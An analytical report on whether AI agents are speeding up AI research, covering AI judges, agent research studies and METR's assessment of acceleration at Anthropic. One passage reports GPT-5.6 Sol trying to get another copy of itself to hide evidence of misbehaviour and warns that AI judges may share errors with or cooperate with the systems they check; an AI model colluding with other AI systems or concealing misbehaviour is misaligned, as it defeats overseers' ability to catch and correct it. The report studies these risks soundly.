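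Davidson's claim that progress would still accelerate assumes that the data problem slows every step by about the same proportion. Suppose successive steps would take 12, 9 and 6.75 months without it. If each takes 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, still shorter each time. But if the multiplier, here 1.5, grows by more than a third from one step to the next, each step takes longer than the one before. Reed's argument suggests that it could grow, because AI systems' results may become harder to check as the systems move further beyond work that people understand. Davidson expects better learning methods to remove part of the slowdown over time.

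Neither of them has measured how the cost changes from step to step. The direct evidence is recent and covers only the near future. METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months. METR said it was not confident in this conclusion and that its view of these obstacles had changed several times during the review. Cunningham and colleagues think that better filtering of pretraining text gives a one-time gain, but that AI systems could help produce the practice environments used in post-training.

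### Using AI systems as judges

If AI systems could reliably judge work that is hard to check, testing would cost less and data would be less scarce. Suppose a human expert charges $100 to assess a result and an AI judge costs $1. If detecting a one-point gain takes 39,000 results from each of the two versions, assessing them would cost $7.8 million with human experts and $78,000 with AI judges.

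Random mistakes by the judge hardly affect this advantage. If the judge is right 90 per cent of the time on both good and bad work, a one-point gain appears as 0.8 points. The laboratory then needs about 61,000 results per version, and the judging costs $122,000. That is still a small fraction of what human experts would cost, although the agents also have to produce the extra results.

Mistakes that the judge shares with the system it judges are much more serious. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks, and 20 of its 50 failures contain a mistake that the judge would also make. The judge passes those 20, so the agent scores 70. A change that turns five failures the judge catches into failures it misses raises the score to 75 without improving the agent. A change that corrects five of the shared mistakes leaves the score at 70, although the agent now solves 55 tasks. The laboratory would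 keep the first change and reject the second, and running more tests would only make it more certain of the wrong choice.

Such mistakes are likely when the judge is a copy of the agent or was trained on the same data. If the laboratory also trains the next model on work the judge has approved, that model learns the mistakes too. A judge might also cooperate with the system it is supposed to check. The internal incidents that OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

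Davidson argues that people can often check an answer more easily than they can find it, and that the same should hold for AI. This argument is good where the judge can run a program or verify a proof, because the result does not depend on the judge's opinion. It is weaker where the judge has to decide what counts as good work. Reed reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

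Laboratories can reduce the risk by using judges from different model families and by having people check a random sample of the verdicts. In the example above, 29 per cent of the results that the judge passed were wrong. Experts could estimate this error rate to within about five percentage points by checking 300 of those results, which would cost $30,000 at $100 each. But that estimate would be too imprecise to show whether a one-point gain is real. At $100 per result, having people judge 7,800 pairs of results would cost about $1.6 million.

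## What AI agents have achieved in AI research so far

AI agents have done best at AI research when a program can check each result within minutes, and worst when an expert has to read and judge the work. In the studies published so far, the time and effort needed to check results seem to affect the agents' success more than the technical difficulty of the work.

### Results that a program can check

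AlphaEvolve is a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. A user supplies a working program and a way to score it. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to the code, an evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the most promising versions go into the prompt for the next round. This works for any problem whose solutions can be scored automatically, including many in mathematics. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the agent was tested on more than 50 open mathematical problems, matching the best known solution on about 75 per cent of them and improving on it on 20 per cent.

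Google also used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of Gemini. Training a language model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and a kernel has to divide each multiplication into blocks that suit the chip. AlphaEvolve found a better way to choose the blocks, which made the kernel 23 per cent faster but cut total training time by only 1 per cent. A 23 per cent gain in speed shortens the kernel's running time by about 19 per cent. The kernel must therefore have taken up only about 5 per cent of training time, which is the most that any improvement to it could have saved.

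A 1 per cent saving on a $500 million training run is worth $5 million. It is a small contribution to algorithmic progress, because efficiency that triples each year rises by 1 per cent about every three days. The saving in engineers' time may matter more. Google DeepMind reports that tuning a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

Some later gains are much larger. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna used the agent to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google's engineers had already tuned Gemini's code heavily, and an agent can probably make larger improvements to code that has been optimized less.

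The starting code matters even more in a test that Anthropic runs on every model it releases. The company gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. These results equal 1.6 doublings in speed for Opus 4, 5.7 for Mythos Preview and two for the person.

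A 52-fold speed-up on this task does not make research 52 times as fast. Anthropic itself warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Code that runs at 1 per cent of a chip's peak speed can become 52 times as fast and still reach only 52 per cent of that peak. Laboratories have already tuned the code for their largest training runs, so they could not speed it up nearly as much.

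Faster training code also shortens only the time spent waiting for runs to finish. Somebody still has to choose the experiment and decide whether its result will hold in a larger model. The 4-fold figure for humans covers only a single working day, and a team of specialists might get far beyond it in a month. The test is most useful for comparing one Claude model with the next, because Anthropic has kept the task the same.

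### Research with a score

Agents had more freedom in a study that Anthropic published in April 2026. They investigated how well a strong model can learn from a weaker model's supervision, which matters if people are to oversee AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 per cent means that the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent means that it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

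In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, such as lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. For each attempt, an agent chose a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and submitted the trained model to a separate program for scoring. The five agents could read one another's results and build on them.

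The score measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method closes. A method that raises a model from 40 to 70 per cent has closed half the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. The mean is zero if the model fails to improve on any one of them, so a method gained nothing by improving the model on one benchmark while making it worse on another.

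The agents found methods that reduced the misbehaviour for all ten problems. These methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the problems. Each person had up to eight hours. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 per cent.

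This comparison favours the agents, and Chen and colleagues do not present it as a direct contest. The agents could see how their ideas performed and try again, but the researchers could not. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 methods per problem, while people supplied about four ideas per problem. Agents would win easily even if their ideas were no better than people's. If the quality of all the ideas followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would lie about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four only 1.0.

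Part of that advantage is real, because the agents' attempts are cheap. Chen and colleagues put the cost of inference at about $4 an hour per agent, so running five agents for 48 hours costs about $960. One researcher costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day at the study's rate of $150 an hour. Agents can therefore try 150 methods for less than the cost of one researcher's day, which is useful wherever a trial takes 30 minutes on one chip. Chen and colleagues also note that more serious misbehaviour may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and that observing it may take many long runs.

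The agents' methods may also have damaged the models' general abilities more than the headline result suggests. A method failed the study's capability check only if it lowered the score on a test of general ability by clearly more than the margin of error. Each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so a drop of up to 11 to 13 points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

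In 30 further runs, each set of agents started from one of the human ideas. They did no better than agents that chose their own direction, so Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That is a fair conclusion about choosing a training method, but people had already provided much of the direction this research needed by picking the ten problems and the benchmarks.

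In an extension of the study that comes closer to recursive self-improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The released Opus 4.8 scores two points higher than Sonnet 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best of more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours brought the early version to 65 per cent on a safety audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The true gap is probably wider, because Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit and the 65 per cent comes from its best attempt. Chen and colleagues did not test whether such gains would persist after further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

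### Research that an expert has to judge

Much AI research has no score to optimize and instead requires choosing a hypothesis, deciding what evidence would settle it, and noticing when an approach has failed. Some developers have tested agents on this kind of work by submitting AI-written papers to conferences. The Japanese company Sakana AI, for example, submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist system to a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

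In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that peer review is a weak test. When two committees at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, judged the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. AI-written papers are also cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and report only the acceptances. If a worthless paper has a 10 per cent chance of getting in, a developer who submits 20 of them has an 88 per cent chance of at least one acceptance.

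Kirgis and colleagues therefore used what they call shadow evaluations. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, so the agent cannot look up the findings. The paper's authors then grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One studies the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other is about AI models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data no longer resemble the old.

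The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. They had five days for each question, later extended to six, with $3,000 in credits for running the model, separate credits for GPUs, and access to the web. They could delegate work to other copies of the model and get reviews of their drafts from a subagent and three outside AI tools.

The agents did all the engineering themselves, except for one bug in the agent software that people had to fix. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators to predict whether the agents would get stuck on errors they could not resolve, and nine of the 11 who answered expected that they would. The original authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

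The agents began with sensible hypotheses, which resembled the original authors' early ideas, but dropped them after quick tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. On the personas question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. On the tables question, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that the detector it was looking for was impossible. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts. The agent did not resume the search, although it had more than 100 hours left.

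The agents stayed in these dead ends despite criticism. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although the agents could check their budgets at any time and had been told to use what was left.

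Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex software to find out whether the agent software had caused the failures. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. It did find a more realistic dataset, but most of the other failures recurred. The team also asked Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, to improve the agent software using logs of earlier pilot runs. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single run, and none of them seemed to fix the underlying problems.

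Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents fail. The collaborators' median forecast had been a 30 per cent chance of a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance, and at that rate two failures in a row would happen about half the time. It would take 29 questions, all ending in rejection, to rule out a success rate above 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

The reviewers may have been harsh, because they knew that an AI system had written the papers and they had answered the same questions in their own way. Some leading members of the team also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But neither bias explains why an agent would abandon its search after five hours or leave more than $1,700 unspent, so how the agents failed is better evidence than the reviewers' judgments. A fairer objection is that the agents had to hand in a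 paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results. The original researchers also had months to work and far more GPU time. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

The agents that beat the human ideas on misbehaviour used the same model as the agents whose papers the experts rejected, so the model cannot explain their different results.

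| | Ten kinds of misbehaviour | Two open research questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Feedback | A score after about 30 minutes of training | AI reviews of a draft paper |
| Attempts | About 150 per problem | A few approaches per question |
| Outcome | Beat the best human idea on all seven problems compared | Both papers rejected |

The most obvious difference is that one group of agents could quickly get a reliable score. The agent software and the subjects also differed, so this is not a controlled comparison.

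### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern, a goal its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set the previous October. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim is compatible with the failures Kirgis and colleagues found, because a person still chooses the task and judges the value of the result.

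Agents also need a good deal of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That figure excludes tasks that failed or had an uncertain outcome. If agents succeeded at 70 per cent of all such tasks, for example, they would have finished fewer than 35 per cent without help. The figures also rely on an AI classifier to judge whether each task succeeded.

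OpenAI also reports that its research organisation uses 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds a full day to the total. High-level planning accounts for very little of what the agents write. They seem to be most useful for fixing technical problems. Attendance fell at the sessions where several OpenAI teams help researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

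### Will judgement improve as coding did?

The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert expects agents to become central to AI development but does not expect an intelligence explosion. His *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) lists three assumptions behind recursive self-improvement: models keep producing better models, each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last, and the loop loses no efficiency as it runs. He thinks friction undermines all three, and that waste and repetition increase as a laboratory adds compute and agents. He therefore expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

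His main reason is that agents are good at improving one number at a time, whereas the best researchers make many improvements work together. He says more than 90 per cent of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially when the model must not get worse at other things. The loss of instruction-following in the study by Chen and colleagues is an example of this. Anthropic has also run into the kind of friction he describes. Its agents produce code faster than people can review it, and its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue.

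The evidence on repetition is mixed. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98 per cent of the methods for reducing sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with the user) relied on the same basic technique, yet scores kept rising. Two extra agents that had to propose more novel methods did at least as well on the benchmarks, which suggests that the agents' usual habits left some good methods untried. Sharing results seemed to help. The agents closed 23 per cent of the gap on sycophancy with a shared forum and 17 per cent without it, though each figure comes from a single run. Lambert's claim that the losses grow with the number of agents needs a more direct test, with small and large teams working on the same problem.

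Anthropic suggests that research judgement may be like other abilities that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire. The company took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a person had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each answer with the person's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the person's choice 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

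These figures are encouraging but easy to overrate. Each has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, and Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the person had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. If good and bad human choices were equally common, a model with these scores would improve on the person's choice about 42 per cent of the time. Choosing the next step in a session is also a much smaller decision than abandoning a project after three days, which is the kind of decision the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study handled worst.

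Anthropic's fallback argument is that judgement may not matter so much. Ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers mostly scale up a system, see what breaks and fix it. Claude is already good at this work, so each person can direct much more of it even if Claude never develops good judgement. The argument is sound for faster progress with people in charge, but less convincing for full automation. Most of the past gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured came from two discoveries, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, and a loop that only scaled and repaired existing systems might miss the next discovery of that size.

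The comparison with coding has a weakness too, because research judgement has no automatic test, though a reliable AI reviewer could provide one. Kirgis and colleagues note that their AI reviewers rejected the agents' drafts and found many of the right faults, so developers might be able to train agents on such verdicts. But both drafts deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. Testing the same reviewers on a mix of good and bad unpublished papers would show whether they can tell the difference.

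## Whether AI progress has already sped up

AI agents can complete many research tasks without making a laboratory's models improve faster. To show that AI has sped up AI progress, a study has to establish that models now improve faster and that AI's contribution to the research is the cause. It also has to rule out the simpler explanation that the developer bought more compute.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, contains a similar test. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the policy defines a doubling as a year in which Anthropic makes as much progress as it would in two years at baseline. The policy compares progress with both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than extra staff or compute, must plausibly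 account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring further acceleration. The policy distinguishes such a doubling from a doubling of researchers' productivity, which is much easier to achieve.

### From code to the pace of a laboratory

Claude writes about 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, but that share doesn't show how much more code the company produces than before. Total output has grown fivefold if people write as much as they used to, but it hasn't grown at all if they now write a fifth as much. In either case, the new code may not make a model better.

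Anthropic tries to measure research more directly in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that laboratories report how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee their agents, and how they allocate compute. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the first of these. On this index, Claude led under 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, still under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

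If people would otherwise have done the 26 per cent of the work that Claude leads, and now spend no time on it, they can do the same research 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The gain is larger if Claude also helps with the rest, and smaller if much of the work it leads is work that nobody would otherwise have done. An index of shares does not show which of these cases applies.

Even a real gain in individual productivity speeds up a laboratory's overall progress by a smaller factor. Ajeya Cotra of METR gives two reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). First, models improve partly because training runs grow, and faster researchers don't speed up that part. Second, improving algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two have equal weight in a Cobb–Douglas production function, the pace of algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour.

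If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. The table applies Cotra's reasoning to these numbers, measuring overall pace by the growth of effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

| Gain in every researcher's productivity | Pace of algorithmic progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4-fold | 2 times | 1.4 times |
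| 10-fold | 3.2 times | 2 times |

Doubling a laboratory's pace therefore requires each researcher to get roughly ten times as much done. Cotra compares this to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same effect by hiring more people, however many it hired.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free in its analysis. The team saw benchmark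 scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, and forecasts for a future model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Before the team saw the data, a large acceleration had seemed unlikely because of diminishing returns and the dependence on compute. Team members still disagreed after seeing it.

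The main public evidence on whether AI progress has sped up is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers statistical error within one method of analysis. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Ben Lorica reports that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two possible explanations for the 1.4 estimate. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the speed-up is an artefact. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison with them misleading. The data that Anthropic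 allowed METR to publish are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

A slow baseline would also inflate the result. Suppose a company normally gains 15 index points a year but gained only 12 during the comparison period. If it now gains 24, the measured speed-up is 2, but the speed-up over its normal pace is only 1.6. METR lists an unusually low growth rate at Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 as one reason it might be overestimating the speed-up. Another is that the index favours tasks with easily checked answers, where AI systems improve fastest.

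The estimate may also be too low. Some growth rates appeared to have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical impact. METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

### How much of the speed-up AI caused

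METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current increase in the pace of progress, but calls this guess very uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would be about 1.18. AI therefore makes progress about 1.6 times as fast, which is well short of a doubling. Applying the same share to the ends of the confidence interval around 1.9 gives a range of 1.4 to 2.1 times.

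There is better reason to rule out faster growth in training compute. Anthropic's training runs were already growing before October 2025, so training compute could explain a steeper line only if it began growing faster. In the earlier example, where effective compute normally grows 12-fold a year, doubling the pace means growth of 144-fold a year. If algorithms still improved only threefold a year, training compute would have to grow 48-fold instead of fourfold. Investigators with access to the company's compute records would almost certainly notice that.

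In its summary, METR does not exclude faster growth in experiment compute in the same way. It mentions experiment compute only as a possible bottleneck, and it saw no sign that a shortage would hold back progress over the next 12 months. But a laboratory could keep enlarging its training runs at the old rate while buying chips for experiments, or for running agents, much faster than before. Its models would then improve faster, partly because of AI, but even a doubling of the pace would not be self-sustaining acceleration if it were achieved this way.

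Other causes are harder to rule out from public information. In 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez says that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but cannot explain why it has lasted. METR thinks causes other than AI probably mattered a great deal in late 2025.

An earlier speedup weakens the argument from persistence. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The faster pace lasted for years, and AI systems of the time were too weak to have caused it by doing research. A new method can evidently keep progress fast for a long time, because researchers need years to work through what it makes possible. METR may have had good reasons to rule out such a cause at Anthropic, but its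 reasons are redacted.

Polls of Anthropic's staff add little evidence. In informal Slack votes, users of its most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If fewer than about five index points separate the two models, the increase would exceed 15 per cent per point, the rate at which Cunningham and colleagues' loop sustains itself.

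METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already objected to the staff survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. That month, METR (2026) also warned in a description of its own survey that people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities. That survey asked separately about speed and the value of the work produced, since someone may finish ten times as many tasks by taking on less useful ones.

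Cotra finds the 12-fold figure surprisingly close to her own estimate of about tenfold. Her estimate is sensitive to its assumptions, so the agreement is only limited support for it. Making algorithms improve three times as fast takes nine times the labour under Cobb–Douglas, but 22 times if labour and experiments are complements with a ρ of −0.4.

The bigger difficulty is that faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster. Cotra allows for this by raising her estimate from 4–9 to about 10, but the adjustment could be far larger. After six months at double pace, a laboratory in the example would be about 3.5-fold ahead of its normal path in algorithmic efficiency. If the returns to research are 1, each further percentage gain would then be at least 3.5 times as hard as it would have been. Keeping up the pace would take a further 12-fold increase in labour, to well over 100 times the original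 amount. Nobody at Anthropic claims an increase that large. Either the returns to research are considerably higher than 1, or causes other than AI-assisted labour accounted for more of the acceleration, or the true acceleration is smaller than the index suggests.

### Why public models show less acceleration

The best publicly known models have stayed close to their earlier trend. Epoch AI estimates that the top score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year.

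Models that Anthropic has not released explain some of the difference. METR's data included three recent ones, which Anthropic called Models 2, 3 and 4. According to The Indian Express, their training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Progress inside the company can therefore speed up for months before anyone outside can measure it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the data from internal models contradict the view that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. He concedes that someone looking only at public models could defend that view.

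Unreleased models explain only part of the difference. Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of about 1.7 in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae reports that METR says its own figure is higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Those models account for the step from 1.7 to 1.9, but a large gap remains between Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's.

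Part of that gap may come from the difference between measuring one company and measuring the leader of the whole field. Suppose the best model improves by 15 points a year, and a company that starts 10 points behind catches up within a year. The company gains 25 points, 1.7 times the usual pace, while the frontier moves no faster than before. Catching up is also easier than extending a lead, since rivals have shown what works. It is unclear whether this happened at Anthropic, but it would fit both METR's worry about a slow baseline and its lower estimate of 1.4 with all developers included.

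The two indices also test different things. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd guesses that Anthropic's version gives more weight to coding and work by agents, and Epoch AI's more to mathematics. Combined trends can also mislead by accelerating while their parts grow steadily, as his figures for company revenue illustrate. The leading companies' total revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing at a fairly steady 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's at about 10-fold, so the total accelerated as Anthropic's share of it rose.

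The published estimates of the speed-up also come from different dates and methods, so they do not form a series.

| Estimate | What it covers | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August risk report | Early indicators inside the company | below 2 |
| METR, from the private version of that report | Anthropic's own unpublished figures | 1.97 |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card, September | Anthropic's models | at least 1.5 |
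| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | Anthropic's models | about 1.7 |
| METR, October | Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 |
| METR, October | The same, with other developers' models | 1.4 |
| Epoch AI's index, to September | The best publicly known model from any developer | about 1.1 |

The September figure is Mowshowitz's reading of the card. The figure of 1.97 comes from METR's separate check of the August report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's threshold. But Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

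To Naam, OpenAI's records of real research tasks seemed to show little change through July, but newer figures show a clear rise. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate without help rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that take four to eight hours.

These findings are compatible, because Naam looked at the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time, which can grow much more slowly than the length they complete half the time. Fitting METR's time-horizon curve to OpenAI's figures, with three and six hours as typical task lengths, shows the difference. Between March and October, the 50 per cent horizon rises from about 54 minutes to 2 hours 20 minutes, while the 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. Agents became much better at long tasks but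 remained unreliable on fairly short ones. The exact numbers deserve little trust, because the fit extrapolates well outside the data and researchers may have handed over different tasks by October.

Success rates also varied widely by type of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models. A laboratory that hands monitoring to agents may still have to wait for people to do the rest. OpenAI describes people as a core part of the research loop.

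### Telling a one-off gain from a compounding one

A year of doubled progress could be the start of a compounding process or the full effect of a one-time improvement in how researchers work. METR tentatively found no major bottleneck in the coming year, and inferred from this a significant risk of even faster acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

No one could have answered the question from the index alone by October 2026. Suppose the old pace was 15 points a year and a laboratory gains 30 in the first year after the change. The table compares three ways this could happen.

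| Points gained after | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double pace for one year, then the old pace | 15 | 30 | 37.5 | 45 |
| Double pace throughout | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Pace rises by 15 per cent every quarter | 13 | 30 | 53 | 82 |

During the first year the rows differ by at most about two points, while Epoch AI's confidence interval for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, is almost seven points wide. The rows separate clearly only in the second year, and the models that would show the difference may not be released until months later.

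If the threshold is supposed to trigger precautions, waiting for such proof delays them, and Anthropic did not wait. Zinner traces how the company's position changed in its filings before it sold shares to the public. On 26 October it warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had judged in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

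A decision based on forecasts can come early enough to be useful, but outsiders cannot check it without seeing the forecasts, which Anthropic redacted from METR's report. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and help others go faster. The second reason has some merit, but it applies much less to overall scores than to methods. A laboratory could publish the index score and completion date of each internal model without explaining how it built any of them.

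Repeating the randomised trial described earlier could distinguish the cases sooner than the index can. A laboratory would give similar research teams newer or older models, keep the teams' budgets for experiments equal, and run the trial again with each new generation of models. A one-off gain would produce a large difference between the teams in one generation and small differences afterwards. A compounding process would require the differences to stay large enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

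The laboratory would also have to publish how much compute it spends on training, on trials and on running agents. If algorithms improved twice as fast while compute for trials and agents grew at its old rate, that would be much stronger evidence of self-improvement than the same gain made with ten times as many chips. Anthropic's proposed measure of compute allocation could supply these figures, and OpenAI argues that the law should require laboratories to report such indicators.

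Counts of work done by agents are less informative, because they can rise quickly while people remain the bottleneck. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and the research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. But the remaining tasks may be the hardest to hand over, and a rise in the share of work done by agents doesn't show how long those tasks will take. METR was told that most of the current gain comes from AI assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

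McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing. The analysis would be most useful if it included two dated forecasts of index scores for the next few internal models, one assuming a constant pace of progress and the other a rising pace. An outside evaluator could then check the forecasts as each model finishes training.
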